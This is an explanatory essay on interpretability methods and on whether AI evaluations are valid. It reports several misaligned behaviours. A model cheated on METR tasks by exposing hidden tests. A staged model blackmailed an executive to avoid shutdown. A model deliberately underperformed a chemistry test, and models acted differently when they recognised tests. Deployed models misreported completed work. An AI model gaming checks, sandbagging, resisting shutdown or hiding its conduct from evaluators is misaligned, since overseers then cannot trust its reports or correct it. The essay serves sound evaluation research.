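Suppose an attention head adds 3 units to the score of the correct next word. A later head adds nothing while the first is working, but adds 2 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head therefore removes 3 and brings in 2, so the experimenter measures a loss of 1. Ablating only the later head has no effect. Ablating both heads produces the full loss of 3.

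The head's direct effect is 3, the change in the output when its value changes and every other component keeps its value from the intact run. This measures the head's contribution in ordinary runs. Its total effect is 1, the change when later components can respond, which measures how much this network would lose without the head. (Retraining without the head would tell us about a different network.) Researchers often ablate a component, measure its total effect and report that as its contribution.

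McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind built to its Chinchilla design. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more to the answer. When they ablated middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

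Backups explained only part of the compensation. Late feed-forward blocks in this model normally lower the score of the leading candidate, and they lowered it less after an ablation had removed the layer that raised it. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from this weaker suppression. Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might train the remaining parts to compensate. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

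McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers on one type of prompt, and they left open whether the effect occurs across the text that a model trains on. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, took up that question with single attention heads. In their main test they ablated the heads of Pythia-1B, an openly available model, on one million tokens of its training text, and they repeated the work on other models. They defined the quantity of interest as follows:

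self-repair = change in the score of the correct word − change in the head's direct effect

In the example with the backup head this is −1 − (−3) = 2. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, in models of several sizes and families. It was nearly always incomplete, and it varied too much between tokens to be described by a fixed percentage. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

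Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalization step, which researchers usually ignore. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before the transformer computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. Suppose the score is 12, of which the head supplied 3. If removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger, the new score is 9 × 1.02 = 9.18, so the score falls by 2.82 instead of 3. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the remaining contributions grew in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though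 the head's own contribution to that score was positive.

A researcher who lists a network's important components by ablating them one at a time will therefore underrate some and miss others. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about the underrating, since a head that keeps 30% of its effect is usually still visible. Mueller worries more about the missed components. He uses a stock example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would identify no cause. Networks may duplicate some kinds of work more often than others, and ablating single components would then systematically miss those kinds. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous causes in a large language model. Backup heads, which compensate only after another component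 fails, were already well documented.

Researchers can address this by ablating components in combination, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. It takes fewer experiments to ablate a component that a first search has found and then search again, which would reveal the backup head in the example. Researchers can also inject a component's activation where it is normally absent, as denoising does, and see whether the behaviour appears.

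### Unnatural internal states

Self-repair makes a component's contribution look smaller than it is. Interventions can also produce effects that have no counterpart in the undisturbed network, as with the unit that is 0 until zero ablation turns it on. Using real activations from other inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as Grant and colleagues prove geometrically. Suppose that over all ordinary inputs, the values of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). One input puts the pair at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). A patch that copies the first unit's value from the first input into a run on the second produces (1, 1). Each value occurs on ordinary inputs, but the pair is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Given enough swaps, the same thing happens with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

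Grant and colleagues then measured the states that three common methods produce in practice. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations to push the network from one answer to another. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third is distributed alignment search. All three produced states further from the network's natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other.

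This doesn't show that the conclusions drawn with those methods are wrong. Some departures are harmless. If the next layer depends only on the difference between two units, adding 5 to both changes nothing that follows. Others are what Grant and colleagues call pernicious, and they built a small network to show how one can mislead. It has four inputs and three hidden units, and it answers A when the sum of the hidden units is above zero and B otherwise. The third hidden unit is

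max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The two natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit is 0 for all of them. The average difference between the A states and the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as an experimenter would hope. But the third hidden unit is now 0.5 and the other two are 0. The patch has produced the right answer through a route that no natural A uses. (With the other B state, the patched network does use one of the normal routes.)

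They also extended this network so that its answer depended on another number representing the context. The same patch then gave A in some contexts and an unexpected third answer, C, in others, although the context alone wouldn't have led to C. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of context would have seen nothing wrong.

Researchers can reduce the problem by penalizing unnatural states during the search for an alignment. Grant and colleagues used a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, they added a light version of the penalty to the usual training of distributed alignment search, and the distance between patched and natural states fell without loss of accuracy. On artificial data, the usual training gave a distance of 0.032 on a standard measure, and training on a modified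 form of the penalty alone gave 0.007. The interventions were more than 99% accurate in both cases. Grant and colleagues concede that a small distance doesn't rule out hidden routes, and that they have no general test for whether a departure from natural states is harmful.

They give strong evidence that interventions often put a network into unnatural states, but weaker evidence that these states do harm. The harmful cases come from networks built to display them, and none of the examples shows a published finding about a large model being overturned for this reason. The reasonable precaution is to report how far an intervention moves the network from its normal states and to repeat the test in varied contexts, because a result that depends on a hidden pathway is likely to fail in some of them.

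### From presence to role

Reports of these experiments often fail to separate claims that need different evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out principles for doing so in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by their internal workings. The table below applies the paper's distinctions to a language model choosing between "is" and "are".

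| Claim | Experiment that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the number of the subject | Train a classifier to recover it from the activations, and test the classifier on new sentences | Whether anything later in the network depends on it |
| The network uses that information | Change the number from singular to plural inside the network, leave the rest alone, and check that the verb changes | Which components normally carry it, and whether the altered state is a natural one |
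| A given head matters for the choice of verb | Ablate the head, and compare the damage with that from ablating other heads | What the head does, and how much of its contribution a backup replaced |
| The head copies the number of the subject to the verb's position | Work out which later activations should change if this is so, and which should not, then patch the head and measure them | Whether another role would lead to the same predictions |

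A network can hold information that its training task doesn't require, such as the grammatical properties that models encoded in a study Hu and colleagues cite. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place evidence from classifiers on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a chat model will refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues don't conclude that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might produce both the refusal and the pattern that the classifier detects.

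A component can also matter for reasons unrelated to the information it carries. For example, the small differences between 8, 10 and 12 might reveal whether the subject is plural, while the rest of the network depends only on the unit staying above 5. A classifier would find the information and zero ablation would wreck the output, but it would be wrong to conclude from these two results that the network uses this unit to choose its verb. Mean ablation would expose the mistake, because fixing the unit at 10 removes the information without harming the output. The reverse error is possible with the backup head. The network uses what the first head supplies, but a researcher who counts only losses above 1.5 as important would miss that head.

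Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role because many roles can produce the same effect. If removing a head makes the model choose the wrong verb, the head might supply the subject's number, locate the subject, or keep some later unit within its usual range. They advise stating the operation in advance and deriving predictions about where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Causal abstraction does this systematically for the output, and an experimenter can apply the same idea to the intermediate steps.

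Mueller gives a small example of such a step. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list, and their circuit included a feature in the fourth attention layer that promotes the next item. The circuit did not explain how this feature arises, because the method kept only components with a measurable effect on the final answer. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what affects the feature's activation. He found a chain from features that respond to particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. This supported the proposed role but narrowed it, since the feature responded mainly to numbers rather than to all ordered lists. He labelled the features by hand, so their names are less certain than the links between them.

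In such a chain, one component of the network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, while changing the first leaves the output as it was. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves his life, but the boulder doesn't save his life. A claim about a whole pathway therefore needs a test of the whole pathway as well as of its parts.

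Roles can also fit together in more than one way, which Hu and colleagues treat as a further question about organization. Suppose patching head A changes both component B and the output. A may act on the output through B, or it may act directly while B only strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, because a change to A reaches everything after it. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for this purpose, sends the altered value of A to one chosen component and gives all the others the original value. If the output still changes when A's new value can't reach B, then A affects the output by a route that doesn't pass through B.

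Two of Hu and colleagues' principles apply to all of these claims. First, the result depends on how the researcher measures it, as the comparison of ablation methods shows. Second, the choice of which parts to test is itself a hypothesis. A researcher who looks for important units will find some, even if the network stores the relevant quantity as a combination of hundreds of units. A test on combinations might then explain more with fewer parts. Hu and colleagues want researchers to revisit this choice after each round of experiments, to see whether a different level of description holds up better as conditions change.

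Counterfactual claims, the highest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, concern a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused it if some activation had been different. An experimenter can easily test a claim about a specified activation by rerunning the same prompt with that activation changed. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision. The difficulty arises when the claim is about a concept, such as what the model would have done had it represented the request as harmful. To test that, the experimenter needs to know which change in the activations changes that concept and no other. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. If harmfulness and rudeness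 always occur together in her prompts, no experiment on those prompts can show which of them she has altered.

The set of prompts also limits what a researcher can conclude from a successful intervention. If changing a layer's activations makes the model refuse, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. They don't take this to show that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's restrictions).

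## From test results to the same model in use

An intervention that succeeds on one set of prompts may fail on another, and the result of any behavioural test may likewise not hold on other prompts. A company that tests a language model before releasing it wants to know how the model will act for millions of customers. Because the weights are the same in the test and in everyday use, the company can focus on showing that the differences between the two situations don't matter, without having to argue that two samples belong to one kind, as Rutherford did about gold and lead.

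Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of programming problems, and a company concludes that customers can trust it to repair their software. That conclusion takes three steps. First, a grading program marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and the share of passes becomes the score. The company then treats the score as a measure of skill at software engineering. Finally, it assumes that the model will show the same skill for customers, whose requests, tools and instructions will be different. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong.

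### From answers to a score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 and AI companies then widely used to report progress. Each problem comes from a bug that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a human programmer later fixed. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. It succeeds if the changed code passes a set of automated tests that the model is not shown.

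OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because one of the company's models, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one set of tests calls a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description.

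About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. OpenAI picked the 138 because a model had struggled with them, so the rate of faults among the other 362 is probably lower. But even if all of those are sound, a model that followed every description correctly would score only about 84%, unless it guessed what the faulty tests required. The best scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room for scores to reflect further progress.

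The audit also found that scores can be too high because models have seen the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others about the problems, and all three could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it reproduced from memory a parameter in the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not clearly ask for it. Faulty tests lower a capable model's score and memory raises the score of any model that has seen the answers, so a score of 80% doesn't show how large either effect was.

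OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by this estimate only about 510 tasks are sound, so at least 75 or so of the passes must have come from broken ones. Some of these may be undeserved, since the engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks were lax enough to accept an incomplete repair. OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so its choice of what to audit should be treated with caution. The tasks are public, however, so other programmers can check the faults it describes.

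### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is named for. A perfect grader doesn't guarantee it, because researchers may disagree about what should count as showing the property.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them, ran into this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The organization has used this measure to follow progress from one model to the next. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected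 answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

These figures measure different things. The first estimates how long a task the model will complete by permitted means. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The last estimates how well the model can get a pass by any means, which takes some skill with software but isn't the skill the tasks were written to measure. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval became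 enormous, even though discarding them seems neutral.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to the test might have produced different figures. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

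Tests of a model's values are harder to interpret than tests of skill. An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests asking whether a model would do better if it knew it was being tested. That knowledge doesn't help with a physics question, but it does help with a test of honesty. The essay's main example comes from ANIMA, a benchmark meant to measure concern for animals. A traveller in Thailand asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary, and the model does well if it raises the treatment of the elephants. But people who discuss the two together online are nearly always animal advocates explaining why the sanctuary is better. A model could therefore give the approved answer by continuing a familiar pattern, and might still ignore animals when it plans a menu or a shipping route.

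The essay also reports that, among six models, those with higher scores on an earlier version of the benchmark tended to score higher on a set of logic puzzles. Its author suspects that both tests reward skill at guessing what the questioner wants, but concedes that six models are weak evidence. Newer models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce the same correlation. But the objection about the elephants doesn't depend on the correlation. To answer it, the benchmark's designers would have to show that the scores predict what models do when nobody has hinted that animals matter.

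### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even a test with a perfect grader and a clear meaning may be too small. If a model fails at random with probability p on each prompt, then

probability of no failure in n prompts = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts, the chance that a test of 1,000 prompts shows no failures is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.90. If customers then use the model 10 million times, they can expect about 1,000 failures.

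To learn what a clean test does rule out, one can look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures therefore rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, and a rate that high would produce about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

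The rule assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the uses the company wants to predict, so a thousand rewordings of fifty questions provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber them. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms for each real failure.

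Evaluators can find failures faster by choosing difficult prompts, but the results then don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an OpenAI test set of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. On the harassment prompts in this set, GPT-5.1 gave an unacceptable answer 29.4% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate of harassment was 70.4 per 100,000 answers, about 400 times lower. The two rates also don't always rise and fall together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content in real traffic rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, while the rate on the difficult prompts was zero for both models.

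Staged scenarios are even further from ordinary use. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes a test in which a model read fictional company emails, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him. The test shows that the model can attempt blackmail under those conditions, but we can't use it to estimate how often the model would do so in a real office, because nobody knows how often similar conditions arise there.

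Stratified sampling finds failures efficiently, as testing on difficult prompts does, and also estimates how often they occur in everyday use. Suppose that 1 in 100 conversations concerns drug doses, and that the model fails on 1 in 100 of these and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random prompts will probably miss the problem, but a test of 1,000 conversations about doses will show about ten failures, and dividing that failure rate by 100 estimates the overall rate. However, the evaluator has to know which kind of conversation is likely to produce failures and how common it is. Williams and colleagues mention stratified sampling as a possible improvement on their own method, which draws conversations evenly. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

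### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will show particular faults after release. They take conversations that people had with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for a fixed list of faults, and the share of replies with each fault is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same check on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

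Outsiders can't do this with private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether a public collection could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models. They took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each. GPT-5 graded the replies for 19 faults, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. They compared the fault rates with those in at least about 200,000 real conversations for each model. If a fault never appears in 100,000 samples, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% on its rate.

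On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rate, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. If the WildChat forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate would normally be between 1 and 110. Forecasts this accurate are useful for telling rare faults from common ones, since the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but much less useful for choosing between two models. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three of the models, WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts based on recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

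Forecasts from the public data were least accurate for the six faults most closely tied to agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools instead of only answering. These faults include misreporting completed work, lying about tools and promising to do something in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times larger for these than for the others. That figure probably reflects a few very large misses, because the average error over all the misalignment faults, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The public data did badly on agentic faults because about 67% of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user and 3% consisted only of a greeting, which gave a model few chances to misreport a long job. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic use is much less common than in OpenAI's coding product, so the study provides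 little evidence of how well the forecasts would do there.

Better conversations alone would not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 from recent private conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so that the users' messages were the same. Most of the largest errors remained. They suspect that the test ran the model on different software from the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, a change in the surrounding software can alter the rate of a fault even when the weights and the users' messages are the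 same.

Reproducing live conditions is hardest when a model uses tools, because a tool's response depends on files, websites and other people. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be more realistic, but it could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. According to a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests.

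The same kind of grader judged both the simulated and the real replies, so comparing the forecast with reality tests only how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader regularly misses some form of deception, it will miss it in both sets of replies, and the forecast will still look accurate. More data would not fix this, so the verdicts need to be checked separately.

Another result from Sheahan and Carroll bears on construct validity. They ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers, and ranked the models on the results. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios to draw out deception and resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. One explanation is that everyday conversations reveal a general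 tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations. The other is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, and so doesn't isolate what it was designed to measure. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which is right. Comparing the models on only Petri's most serious scenarios would help to decide.

### Evaluation awareness

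All of these forecasts would fail if the model behaved differently because it recognized a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure only this ability, not the tendency to think about being tested and act on it. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked in up to five ways which kind each one was. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

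Some of this may be sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the replies in a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge found conversations with Claude models more lifelike than conversations with other models, whatever the user had asked for. The study adjusts for this, but the effect shows how easily a measurement of awareness can pick up something else.

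Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When the model had only continued real users' conversations, all three measures of awareness stayed within 2.6 times the rate in live use.

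These experiments asked the models outright. Models that aren't asked mention the possibility of a test much less often, though GPT-5.2's reasoning did so in between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model may also register the possibility without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of each of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the activations barely predicted which answers would. As with a subject's grammatical number, finding the information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "test" side. They report that three of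 them (two Olmo models and the smaller Qwen model) then mentioned being tested more often, but this doesn't show an effect on how safely the models behave.

Two kinds of intervention provide evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. The simpler one is to tell them. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated one experiment with an opening sentence stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation and designed to test the model's behaviour. The bias fell sharply in almost all the models tried. But the sentence may work as a request to be careful, so the result doesn't establish how much a model's behaviour would change if it suspected a test on its own. Without the added sentence, most models showed few clear signs of suspicion. Runs that did show them had somewhat less bias, but something in the prompt might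 have caused both the suspicion and the lower bias.

The other approach changes the activations. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with test recognition having reduced the misbehaviour, but, as with any ablation, the result needs a comparison with changes to unrelated features. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports a similar experiment on several open reasoning models. Pushing the models towards or away from test awareness significantly changed their safety behaviour, but the effect differed from model to model, so evaluators can't apply a single correction to every model's scores.

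Li and colleagues point out that a model that detects that it is being tested might behave worse rather than better, because it has concluded that its actions have no real consequences. A model might also hide an ability. CSIS describes a chemistry test in which a model saw a note saying that it would not be released if it did too well, and reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly.

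Larger tests can't make up for this. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those. An evaluator who runs 30,000 prompts without a failure would normally conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But only 300 of the prompts could have revealed a failure, so the result rules out only rates above 1 in 100. Another 30,000 prompts of the same kind would lower that limit to 1 in 200, while 30,000 prompts that the model took for real would lower it to 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows how close current models come to this extreme. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

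## From one network to others of different seeds and sizes

A company that tests a model before release knows that its customers will use the same weights. Researchers who publish an experiment on a language model usually also want to draw conclusions about models with different weights, so they need to know which properties of one network recur in others.

### Model instances as samples

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats a trained network as a sample from a larger population, much as a psychologist treats a participant. He defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. The seed fixes the starting weights and often the order of the training data, so networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds are as closely related as separately trained networks can be.

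Readers can judge a sample only if they know which population it is meant to represent. That population might be every network that one training recipe could produce, or every transformer trained on English text, and evidence about the first may be only weak evidence about the second. Testing a network on more sentences doesn't add networks to the sample. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, which makes their result for Gemma precise, but the sample size for a claim about Gemma's training recipe is still one.

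Released models, such as the seven that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, aren't a random sample of possible models, so testing several of them helps less than one might expect from their number. Trott compares the problem to psychology's long reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from causal inference theory and ask researchers to state the conditions under which they expect a result to transfer.

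### Ablating a network and retraining without a part

In machine-learning papers, "ablation study" can mean either of two experiments. In one, researchers damage a trained network and measure the loss. In the other, they train a new network without one component, such as a type of layer or a stage of training, and compare it with a network trained with that component included.

Deleting a component from a trained network and training a new network without that component can give opposite answers about whether it matters. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0, and deleting the attention heads in its fifth layer raises the loss to 2.6. A new network trained without those heads might reach 2.02 because it learned a different arrangement. The first network would then depend heavily on the heads, even though the same training recipe can reach nearly the same loss without them.

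Removing a component and retraining the network alters the whole course of training, and the two networks may differ by chance as well as because of the missing component. Comparing training recipes therefore requires several seeds per recipe, so that researchers can compare the difference between recipes with the variation within each one.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from training on artificial strings, such as patterns of matched brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. Most of its comparisons use one run per recipe to save computing power, but the most important one, at 3 billion parameters, uses three seeds per recipe. Without the extra stage, the three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of general tasks. With it, the scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, clearly more than the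 spread between seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the baseline alone varied by 1.6 points across seeds. A researcher with a single seed could have reported either that the extra stage harms grammar or that it helps.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a cleaner result. It compares two ways of training a model of half a billion parameters, with three seeds each. On one measure of success with 3,213 programs, the worst seed under the new method beat the best seed under the old one by 4.36 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, the new one would take all three top places by luck in 1 of 20 cases, since there are 20 ways to choose three runs from six. That alone would be modest evidence, but the gap is also about thirty times the difference between the first published seed and the average of the other two, which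 was at most 0.15 points under either method.

Some quantities need fewer seeds than others. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained small models with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the loss was between 0.00 and 0.06 on ten collections of text, and usually about 0.01. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was 0.17 for the ordinary transformer.

Random seeds also affect experiments on a single trained network, because they determine which parts serve as a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares deleting attention heads that copy repeated patterns in Pythia 1B with deleting randomly chosen heads. One random draw gave 36.05% accuracy on a copying test, against a baseline of 4.05%. Eight further draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, so the original draw was extreme. The study recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

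### Five ways to share a mechanism

Claiming that a circuit recurs in another network requires a definition of what counts as the same circuit. Trott borrows an approach from neurophysiologists, who classify cells by function, location, timing and connections even though no two brains are wired alike. He proposes five ways in which networks can match. The table applies them to induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", an induction head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and raises its score as the next word.

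| Respect | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A part that does the same job, wherever it is | Both networks have heads that complete repeated patterns |
| Position | The same job in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | The heads are in the middle layers of both |
| Development | The job appears at the same stage of training | The heads form in both after a few billion tokens |
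| Relation | The part connects to other parts in the same way | In both, an earlier head that tracks the previous token supplies the induction head |
| Configuration | The weights or activations have the same geometric arrangement | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats a match in function as the minimum, and matches in the other respects add to it. He reports that earlier studies found induction heads matching in every respect but the last. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because if the third and seventh heads in a layer exchanged all their weights, the network would compute the same output. Position can therefore be compared between networks only by layer, or by the layer as a fraction of the network's depth.

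Trott tested development and position on a deliberately easy case. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. For four of the sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) they released nine seeds each, all trained on the same data. In these 36 networks he looked for heads that attend to the token just before the current one, a behaviour that should help any model predict text. He ran ten English stories through each network at 16 points in training and scored every head:

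1-back score = average over tokens i of A(i, i − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the share of attention the head gives to token j when processing token i. A score of 0.8 means, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

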